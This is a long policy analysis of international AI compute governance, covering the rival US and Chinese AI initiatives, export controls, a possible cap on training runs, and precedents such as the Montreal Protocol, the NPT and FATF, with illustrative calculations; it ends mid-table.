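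In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June (The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The draft warns that countries can't belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It doesn't name China, but a US official confirmed that countries that also joined the Chinese framework would lose their place in the American one.

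The letter was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when officials meant to send it or whether they might change it first. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* also describes it as unsent. There is no firm evidence that it went out later, so it is safer to treat it as a leaked warning than as settled American policy.

Kazakhstan prompted the alarm. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later the country became a founding member of WAICO. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that Kazakhstan doesn't make the core technology it wants, needs suppliers in both the United States and China, and hopes for a say in the rules. It also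 has critical minerals that the United States would like to buy from a country other than China.

As late as October, RUSI, a British defence think tank, counted Kazakhstan as the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. If Singapore also belongs to both, as mentioned earlier, it either joined after that count or RUSI missed it. Uzbekistan has signed only the Chinese agreement but wants closer cooperation with the United States. IntelliNews (2026) reports that the Kazakh and Uzbek governments both showed little enthusiasm for the American draft.

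*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a US official who doubted that a country could be a trusted partner while joining an initiative that China designed to promote a competing vision. The concern is reasonable if the aim is to keep chips from China, because a partner with close ties to both sides may pass on goods or know-how. But WAICO's agreement doesn't require members to share either, and states that aren't members can smuggle chips too.

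A country with a seat in both groups is useful to a government that wants a worldwide cap on training, because it can host talks and hears what each side would accept. An ultimatum would force such countries to leave one group, and some might choose China. The American licence rule of November already covers Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of WAICO, though the stated reason is the risk of diversion.

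China hasn't demanded the same exclusivity. It invited the European Commission to join WAICO even though the EU had already signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. China gives up little by keeping membership open, since WAICO requires so little of its members.

### Do export controls speed up China's own industry?

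A split in supply chains would matter more than a split between institutions, because the United States and its allies can restrict China only while China needs their products. Critics say export controls have pushed China to build the industry the controls were meant to hold back. Supporters answer that China was building it anyway.

The timing partly favours those who support the US export controls, because China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began before them. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and adopted self-sufficiency targets the following year. SMIC was already making some 7-nanometre chips when the United States issued its broad controls in October 2022. But the government's effort has grown since then. In May 2024 it put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third round of the fund, roughly as much as in the first two rounds together. Reuters reported in December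 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese companies.

It is hard to tell whether the American export controls of October 2022 increased Chinese toolmakers' sales. Naura, the largest of these firms, doubled its revenue from about 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. But its sales had also grown by about 50% in 2022, mostly before the controls. They grew about as fast in 2023 and by 35% in 2024, so there was no obvious acceleration. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC complicate even this comparison, because they had already given Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic tools.

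Much of the disagreement comes from treating all controls as one policy. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China probably encourages Chinese chip design, because it gives Huawei customers who might otherwise prefer Nvidia. A ban on selling memory and advanced chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can make. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura also gain customers from a tool ban, but they have to master machines that took foreign firms decades to develop. SMIC's low yields and Huawei's shortage of memory suggest that, for now, the limits on production matter more than the extra demand.

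The critics would have to prove that China's compute supply grows fast enough under controls to catch up with what it would have been without them. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. As a rough calculation, suppose that without controls China would make the same number and also buy 15% of Nvidia's 23 million. Its total supply would then be about 4.3 million, or 4.9 times Huawei's output alone. Let k be the yearly growth factor of China's supply under controls divided by its growth factor without them. If k is above 1, supply under controls catches up after ln 4.9 ÷ ln k years.

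| Yearly growth under controls | Yearly growth without controls | k | Years until controls leave China with more new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2× | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2.5× | 2× | 1.25 | 7 |
| 2.2× | 2× | 1.1 | 17 |
| 2× | 2.5× | 0.8 | Never |

The bottom row is closest to current estimates. Even Epoch AI's optimistic figures for 2030 imply that Huawei's output only about doubles each year, while the total computing power of chips sold worldwide has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. The controls therefore seem to be holding China back, at least in the quantity of compute. The calculation leaves out rented and smuggled chips and Huawei's Chinese competitors. The 15% figure may also be too high, because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips. Growth rates could change too, especially if China learned to make EUV machines.

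Comparing the supply chain steps that controls cover with those they don't would provide better evidence. If Chinese firms gained market share faster in the controlled steps, after allowing for how difficult each step is, the critics would have a strong case. Similar progress in both would suggest that Chinese industrial policy was the main cause. It would also help to know what Chinese developers buy when they are free to choose. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia after it tried and failed to train on Huawei's chips, which suggests that many would still buy American chips if there were no controls.

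Splitting a supply chain also hurts the countries that impose the controls. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value when the US government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. The suppliers also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

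### Has regulation moved any training?

The clearest cases of training that moved because of regulation come from export controls. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight H100s, the servers could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. The estimates of Chinese rentals abroad suggest that many other companies have done something similar, usually without carrying the data by hand.

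Data centres can move too. In 2019 Singapore stopped approving new ones because they used so much land and electricity, and many operators built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore's rule was not about AI safety, but the operators' response shows that a border may matter little to a company that mainly needs a building, power and a fast connection.

There is no comparably well-documented case of a developer moving a training run to escape a safety law. When California considered a strict AI bill in 2024, OpenAI and other opponents warned that it would drive companies out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill. A milder law has applied since January 2026, and the state remains the centre of American AI development. In Europe, Meta withheld some models from EU users in 2024 because of what it called unpredictable regulation, but that was a decision about where to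 release a model rather than where to train one. Europe's small share of the world's compute is also weak evidence of developers moving, since expensive electricity and a shortage of investment could explain it.

Existing safety laws give developers little reason to move abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so training in another country doesn't avoid the law. Complying also costs little compared with training. The EU's carbon market is a partial parallel. Economists have found little sign that it drove factories abroad, although many of the most exposed industries received their permits for free.

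A cap on training would create a much stronger incentive to relocate. Hiring more lawyers wouldn't let a developer train a larger model than the cap allowed, but renting chips in a country outside the agreement would. The lack of relocation so far is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under a cap. Members could reduce the incentive by banning the sale or use of models trained above the cap. This would work best against companies that depend on customers in member states, and hardly at all against a foreign army or a developer that publishes its model for free.

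### One model under several laws

Developers already face different training-compute thresholds in different places. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other two laws in the table already apply.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
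| Company size | Any | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
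| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws forbids a training run for being too large. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the same category.

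The tenfold difference between the thresholds mainly affects medium-sized developers. At the speed and price assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and those chips cost around $90 million, compared with $900 million for a run of 10^26. A company between the two thresholds has duties in the EU but none under the American laws. A company above both must satisfy all three regulators, but much of the work is the same because one set of safety tests can support all the documents.

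If each extra set of rules costs a developer $3 million a year in staff and legal fees, that is 0.3% of the price of the larger cluster and 3.3% of the price of the smaller one. The company with the larger cluster would hardly notice, while the other might decide to stay out of a market. Regulators could save both companies money by accepting the same incident form, even if each regulator kept its own deadlines.

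Contradictory laws cause a much bigger problem than overlapping ones. A company can send the same report to Brussels and Sacramento, but it can't obey both an American order to stop servicing a Chinese plant and a Chinese order to ignore the American one. ASML may face this conflict. Such conflicts are most likely between rivals, so they are a result of the political split, and a common reporting form won't remove them.

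### What excluded states lose

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that such a coalition can't easily provide verification or legitimacy. Inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the danger is, including in countries the members don't trust, and governments have less reason to follow rules they didn't help write.

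Ryan adds that an attack planned with the help of AI could badly hurt poorer countries, many of which have weak cyber defences and hospitals that would struggle in an epidemic. Yet in Amodei's proposal they appear only as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan also thinks democracies weaken their own claim to write the rules when they design institutions to keep others out. He wants a UN process on verification, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

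His argument applies much more to some compute rules than to others. A chip ban doesn't depend on the target thinking it legitimate. Buyer states may also follow rules they dislike to get chips, as the Gulf states have shown. But inspections in China need Beijing's permission, and threatening to restrict exports won't easily secure it.

Ryan takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model because its designers meant it for rivals as well as friends. Almost every state joined, except India, Pakistan and Israel, but on unequal terms. The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the drafting, and the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to acquire them. In return, those members got a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology and a vaguer promise about disarmament. The precedent suggests that states will accept unequal rules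 if they get something in exchange, so helping to draft the rules may matter less than Ryan thinks.

Ryan also discusses a difficult case for his own side, the negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start work on AI verification early. A sceptic would point out that those negotiators had spent years on the problem and one powerful government still stopped them.

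### The case for overlapping arrangements

Some researchers think several overlapping bodies can do better than one universal body. Guey and colleagues cite earlier work by Cihon and others that found fragmentation has real costs but also lets competing forums experiment and adapt. Europe and California are now running one such experiment, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. If models between those thresholds cause serious incidents, American states will have a reason to lower their threshold. If they don't, the EU will have a reason to raise its own.

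Smaller groups can also agree on more demanding rules. The EU has binding law for 27 countries, while the UN has a forum for discussion. Having several bodies gives states some fallback if one is blocked. The states that Russia blocked at Wassenaar could still coordinate their national controls in 2024. Governments that fear different dangers can take on different duties without first agreeing on which is worst.

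The drawback is that a state can join whichever body imposes the fewest requirements. A state that wants the prestige of taking part in AI governance can now get it without accepting any limits. Guey and colleagues say the designers of these institutions must choose between cohesion and breadth, with clubs that share values accepting a smaller membership and WAICO accepting thinner norms to admit everyone.

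The harm from a split into rival groups depends on whether each group's rule is useful by itself. A European duty to test models protects people even if Indonesia has none, and Indonesia can adopt it later, but a European cap on training achieves much less if a developer can rent chips in Jakarta. Overlapping arrangements therefore work well for testing and reporting. They can support a cap only if every state able to break it belongs to at least one group with an equivalent limit and inspectors the others trust.

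### Would a global regime end the split?

A universal agreement could solve some of these problems. It could set one threshold and one method of counting compute, and give every member access to the same register of chips. It would also leave developers fewer countries to move to if they wanted to avoid the rules. But members would still compete over chips, and the United States would probably keep at least some of its export controls unless the agreement required it to drop them. The United States and China would still disagree, including over who appoints the inspectors and who can change the threshold.

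Other global bodies have split from within. In 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons, frustrated by slow progress on disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, adopted a separate treaty to ban the weapons. None of the nuclear powers joined it. At the World Trade Organization, the United States blocked new judges from being appointed to the appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019 as a result. The EU, China and several other members then set up their own appeals arrangement, which the United States has not joined.

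A dispute inside an agreement can do less damage than one outside it. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, they also set up a joint commission where each could question the other's compliance in private. Some accusations went unresolved for years, but each government could ask about a suspicious site and check the answer against its own satellite images. The United States and China have no equivalent today for asking what the other's large computing clusters are doing.

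## Starting with a group and admitting the rest

A government that can't get a global agreement but doesn't want rival ones can start an agreement with a few states and design it so that others join later. This has worked before. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, began with 16 members in 1989, and more than 200 countries and territories now say they follow its standards.

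AI agreements have also widened, but mostly those that require little of the countries that join. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and a month later China accepted principles drawn from it at the G20. Natorski counts nine non-members of the OECD among the recommendation's 47 adherents in 2024. The recommendation doesn't restrict anyone's access to chips, so it is weaker evidence of how a cap on training would spread than agreements that countries had to give something up to join.

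### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The states that negotiated it didn't want to give up CFCs while their competitors kept using them, so they included a minimum-participation clause. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the protocol could take effect only after at least eleven states had ratified it, and those states had to account for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. It met both conditions in time to start on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed.

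Members then had a year to stop importing CFCs from non-members. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and banned imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member made it more expensive to stay out, because outsiders lost another customer and another supplier. A state could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it was keeping to the protocol's limits.

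The trade ban didn't persuade China and India to join. Both used few CFCs per person but expected to build many refrigerators. The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years, and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

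Those sums were small because chemical companies were close to having substitutes to sell. A country that gives up very large training runs has no such substitute, and $80 million would buy only about 2,600 H100s at the price used earlier.

The minimum-participation clause is easier to copy than the fund, but the numbers would have to change because compute is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, and China has about 10%. If a cap on training took effect once eleven states with two thirds of the world's compute had joined, the United States and ten small allies could start it without China. The compute threshold would have to be above 90% to prevent that. At 95%, any state with more than 5% could block the cap, which today probably means only the United States and China.

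Negotiators could instead name the states that must ratify, but this can give too many of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them haven't, including the United States and China, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

A British-sponsored agreement could use two thresholds. A duty to report large training runs could take effect once eleven states with two thirds of the world's compute had ratified. The same treaty would include the cap on training, but the cap would bind nobody until states with 95% of the world's compute had ratified. Until then, early members wouldn't fall behind outsiders, but they also wouldn't be limiting any training.

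### Nuclear technology in return for inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its first inspection rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and it didn't have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

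The treaty gave states without nuclear weapons a reason to accept inspectors, because only those that opened their civilian nuclear industry to the IAEA could count on buying reactors and fuel. Members also promised not to export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA could inspect how they used it.

In May 1974 India, which hadn't signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test exposed gaps in the existing export rules, and the following year seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on stricter ones. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group didn't agree until 1992 that its members would generally refuse major nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons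 unless it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities.

Three of the four UN members that have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty acquired nuclear weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that India and Pakistan demonstrated their weapons after the treaty took effect, while Israel probably had them before states signed it. The fourth, South Sudan, became independent only in 2011. North Korea joined, called off a withdrawal in 1993, and left in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. A compute agreement could similarly attract almost every state except those that most want to train forbidden models.

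China didn't join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. It was allowed to keep its arsenal as one of the five permitted nuclear powers because it had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date. Giving China a similar exemption from a cap on AI training would defeat the cap's purpose.

### How a list changed banking laws

FATF, which the G7 set up in 1989, has no treaty. In 1990 it published forty recommendations on how governments should stop criminals from using banks. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories it considered uncooperative, and it added eight more in 2001. Most of these places had never agreed to its standards. Members told their banks to take extra care with customers from them, which made ordinary business there slower and more expensive.

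By October 2006 FATF had taken all 23 off the list. Russia, which was on the original list, passed new laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. FATF now keeps a "grey" list of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a "black" list of the worst cases. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that going on the grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

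In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) treat these lists as a way of certifying states. They note that FATF also assesses whether a country achieves eleven practical outcomes, so a government can't pass just by copying the right law.

The method works because most countries need access to the big financial centres, and because tighter banking rules are a fairly small burden on governments. It has done much less to change North Korea and Iran, which have spent years on the black list. Advanced chips are like banking access in that a few states control them and many others need them. But capping training is a larger sacrifice than passing a banking law, and a state that already has enough chips can ignore the list for a while.

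### Three designs for AI

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies the nuclear bargain to chips. A new international agency would set safety and security standards for the most advanced AI and check whether states enforced them. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that passed. A state that failed could regain access by complying.

Belfield thinks the agreement needs only five states to participate actively, the same five that can cut a country off from the most advanced chips. They would begin with a register of advanced chips, which could work with reports from as few as six companies. They would then audit who held the chips and require security features on new ones. They would refuse chips to states outside the agreement only in the last of the four phases, so they could strengthen their existing controls for years before deciding whether to use them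 this way.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. National regulators would license and supervise domestic developers, and the organisation would check the regulators' work. This would keep foreign inspectors out of most AI laboratories, which should appeal to governments that worry about spying. American officials similarly assess whether another country meets international aviation standards, and can bar its airlines from the United States if it doesn't.

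Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. They might also have to write both bans into their own law to be certified. Punishment would follow automatically unless governments agreed to stop it, whereas normally they have to agree to punish a violator, and each hopes to leave it to the others.

Trager and colleagues suggest that states consider starting with a small group, partly because it could make a wider agreement easier to reach. A government that tries to block a global deal has less power if the others can go ahead without it.

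The third design is the conditional AI safety treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). It would require audits of any model whose training passed a compute threshold. Government AI safety institutes would test the model during training, and if they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Governments that disagree about the danger could still sign, since one that thinks AI is safe would expect its companies' models to pass.

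| | What triggers the rule | Reward | Penalty | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | A state wants large numbers of advanced chips | Access to the chips | No large sales until the state complies | An international agency |
| State certification | A state's companies build advanced AI, or it wants to trade in AI products | Free trade in AI products and chips | Import bans, and possibly a ban on chip sales | An international organisation that assesses national regulators |
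| Conditional treaty | A training run passes a compute threshold | None specified; shared benefits and trade look most promising to its authors | The developer must pause; no penalty specified for a state that refuses | Government AI safety institutes |

The Secure Chips Agreement offers a strong reward, but it depends on the United States keeping its promise to supply chips. US policy changes since January 2025 make that promise hard to believe. Belfield wrote about the agreement in September 2024, before any of those changes.

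The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would be hard to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Customs officers would have the same trouble with AI. They might identify a car that runs a Chinese model, but not one whose engineers used a Chinese model to design the brakes. If China were uncertified, the ban might also cover so many goods that members would refuse to apply it.

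The conditional treaty depends on tests that don't yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A national institute might also hesitate to stop its own country's leading company. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, so it can't really start small. A smaller group could still adopt the audits and customer checks first.

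### The problem with admitting China

A group formed to hold China back can't easily admit China later. The current chip controls exist to keep Chinese AI developers and the Chinese military behind. If China met every condition for membership and could then buy Nvidia's best chips, the other members would lose the benefit they had joined for. The Montreal Protocol didn't have this problem, because each new member helped protect the ozone layer for the others.

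Belfield also expects an international AI agency to start without China. He cites the general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger over the chip controls, and American fears of espionage.

The reply is that if China could already buy every chip it wanted, the United States would have little to offer it in return for accepting a cap and foreign inspectors. Belfield adds that the controls are likely to continue whatever happens to his proposal. An agreement that lets China earn back access is therefore less hostile than controls that offer no way to do so.

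The historical evidence is mixed. CoCom had a great deal of leverage over the Soviet Union but never let it join in more than forty years, because CoCom's members preferred a weaker rival to any bargain they could have made.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export rule, and in return India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspectors. The deal came 34 years after India's nuclear test, which had led to the group's creation. India kept its weapons and the other eight reactors, and it still isn't a member of the group, partly because China objects.

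Russia went from FATF's list to membership in only three years, and the Montreal fund brought China in after about one. Members gained little from excluding either country. They used the penalty to change the outsider's behaviour and were glad to drop it.

A country that an agreement is meant to restrain can join it even when the stakes are military. The Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and West Germany ratified it in 1975. But West Germany had American protection in place of the weapons it agreed not to acquire, and nobody can offer China an equivalent.

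The precedents suggest that a chip group could admit China if its members wanted a cap on Chinese training more than they wanted China to be short of chips. A government that mainly fears AI itself might accept that trade, letting China have more chips for ordinary use as long as nobody trained a model above the limit. One that mainly fears China would refuse, because the extra chips could run more military systems even under a cap. Washington now seems closer to the second view, although it let Nvidia sell some chips to China for a share of the revenue, giving up some of its leverage without securing any limit on training.

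The group's leverage also shrinks over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values access to foreign chips at 60 and the drawbacks of accepting a cap and inspectors at 40. If China's own production reduces the value of access by a quarter each year, the bargain stops being worthwhile for China after about 17 months. If the reduction is a tenth each year, the bargain remains worthwhile for almost four years. A group that plans to admit China later therefore needs to have terms ready before Chinese chips make them unattractive.

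### Entry rules that China could meet

A British-led group could publish its entry requirements on the day it was founded. For example, any state could join once it had written the training cap into law, declared every data centre above 10 megawatts and passed a first round of inspections. China could then see what membership required, and existing members would find it harder to invent new conditions when China applied.

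The group would also have to decide who judges an application. If admission requires consensus, one member can keep a qualified applicant out indefinitely. A two-thirds vote would avoid that, but the United States probably wouldn't join a group that could outvote it on admitting China. One compromise is to let inspectors decide whether an applicant meets the requirements and let members overrule them only by a large majority.

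Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its joining as a state. Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as a precedent that a compute agreement could follow.

China is unlikely to accept inspections that don't also apply to the founders. West Germany and Japan raised a milder version of this objection with the United States in the 1960s, when they worried that nuclear inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage. President Johnson responded in 1967 by promising to open American civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA too. The agreement to do so took effect in 1980.

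FATF assesses its founders as well. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to identify who really owned American companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. A compute agreement would therefore need to keep checking its founders and apply the same penalties to them as to everyone else. Under a cap on training, data centers in Virginia and Texas would need to be inspected before anyone asked to inspect those in Inner Mongolia.

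### Review dates and controls that can end

Finke found that none of eight earlier arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, set specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year term for a compute cap signed by the NATO countries and China. A new organisation would spend that time working out when members could safely relax the cap. If members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

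Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind an outsider that suddenly gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

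A small group could use the same review to reconsider the states it excludes. Its chip controls against a particular state could lapse every five years unless members voted to continue them and published their reasons. A fixed date is risky, though, because developers who expected the cap to end might buy chips and prepare large training runs in advance.

Five years is also too long to leave the threshold unchanged. If algorithms improve at the rate assumed earlier, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would by then allow models that would need about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train today. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. A group could review its compute threshold each year and update it in the same way.

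The hardest provision to secure may be a way to lift export controls. In 1974 Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union until the Soviets let their citizens emigrate freely. Russia allowed this from the early 1990s, but Congress didn't remove the restriction until 2012. The MATCH Act could create a similar problem if it prevents a president from relaxing controls on chip-making tools. American negotiators could then promise China only that they would ask Congress to relax them. A better law would keep the controls in place by default but let the president ease them once inspectors had confirmed specific limits on Chinese AI training.

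The order of concessions also matters, which is one reason to start with rented compute. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. China could first declare its large data centres, and the group could license Chinese companies to rent a fixed amount of compute abroad. After a year of successful inspections inside China, the group could begin selling chips in instalments. If Beijing then expelled the inspectors, the group could end the rentals the same day and would lose control only of the chips it had already delivered.

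## The options compared for three rules

A government that chooses between a group, a global regime and a group that widens has to weigh the chance of agreement against how much the agreement would cover. A simple formula sets the two side by side:

expected effect = chance of adoption in time × (share of relevant compute bound × share complying − loss from outsiders' reaction)

A score of 1 means the rule is certain to be adopted, covers all the relevant compute and is obeyed by everyone. The loss is the harm outsiders do in response, for example by attracting developers who want to avoid the rule or by retaliating against members. A large enough loss makes the score negative.

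All the inputs below are illustrative. The formula can compare ways of adopting one rule, but it can't show whether a cap on training is worth more than a reporting duty.

### A duty to report large training runs

Suppose a group that includes the United States but not China binds 80% of the relevant compute, owners of 90% of that compute comply, and outsiders' reaction lowers the score by 0.1. The duty then scores 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62 within the group. A global regime might bind 98% of the compute and get 80% compliance. It would have hardly any outsiders to react, so the duty would score 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.78.

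The global duty is therefore better if states adopt it. But if the group has a 0.6 chance of adopting its version in time, that version's expected effect is 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37. The global duty is then better only if its chance of adoption in time exceeds 0.37 ÷ 0.78, or about 0.47.

The available forecasts are well below that. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions on a public forecasting site, 22 people estimated a 16% chance that by 2030 the United States and China would both join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and a 25% chance by 2035. A treaty creating a reporting duty is only one kind that would count, so its chance should be lower. Neither figure deserves much weight, because there were only 22 forecasters.

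GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a security-policy centre in Geneva, is more hopeful. It relays an argument by the Strategic Foresight Group that governments could agree on a reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with evidence that a model is far more capable than earlier ones. The band would have to cover only a few extreme risks, and governments would need to review it as algorithms improved. This makes a global reporting duty easier to imagine, but even if both countries accepted a threshold, they would still be far from agreeing to tell each other who had crossed it.

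The 80% figure for the group is plausible. ChinaTalk published an estimate that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Some of that is rented from foreign data centres, so a group could require reports on it without China's help. However, total compute is only a rough guide, because most of it probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI. If a few American companies carry out most of the largest training runs, a group that includes the United States could cover more than 80% of those runs.

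Compliance of 90% looks optimistic. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, found summaries for about two thirds of the models that needed one, and most of those it graded were poor. Only one summary came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The true rate may be even lower, because according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office then sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary.

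Reporting that a large training run is under way takes much less work than describing its training data, and far fewer companies would have to do it. The EU already requires such notices for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant developers have also signed its code of practice. These companies own much more compute than the average firm on AIAL's list, so compliance measured by compute could be well above two thirds.

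China's signature would add little if its developers ignored the duty. Suppose China has 14% of the world's compute and reports none of it, while a global regime binds another 84% and the owners of 90% of that compute comply. The regime scores 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.76, nearly the same as before. Most of its advantage over the group therefore comes from the missing loss, the least certain input.

A group that widens scores slightly higher than one that stays closed. If it has a 30% chance of becoming global, its score once adopted rises from 0.62 to 0.67, and the global route then needs a chance of adoption above 0.51 to do better. This slightly overstates the widening group's score because it ignores the years before the other countries join.

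### A worldwide cap on training

For a cap, the share of compute that the group binds is a poor measure of success. If the group binds 80% of the world's compute but China still trains the forbidden model, the cap has only delayed that model, which may be worth much less than 80% of the full benefit. Suppose the delay is worth 0.2, where a cap that holds everywhere is worth 1, and the loss from outsiders' reaction is still 0.1. The group's cap then scores 0.1 if adopted, or 0.06 after multiplying by a 0.6 chance of adoption. If a global cap would score 0.78 once adopted, the global route is better if its chance of adoption exceeds about 0.08.

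In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%, almost exactly the break-even figure. A worldwide cap before 2029 is probably less likely than that, unless the talks since June have improved its chances. The two countries could agree on something much weaker, and a worldwide cap would still need other states to join.

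The group's 0.6 chance is even harder to believe. A cap without the United States would leave out most of the largest developers, and the American government currently wants no such limit. If the group's chance is 0.1, its expected effect falls to 0.01, and the global route needs only a chance of about 0.013 to match it. The two chances also tend to rise and fall together. Anything that frightened the American government into joining a group cap, such as a serious accident with an American model, would probably make it more willing to deal with China too.

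Which states could break the cap depends on the number in it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare name a training limit, and they differ by a factor of a thousand:

| Limit on a training run | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | about 290 | $9 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1 | about 2,900 | $90 million |
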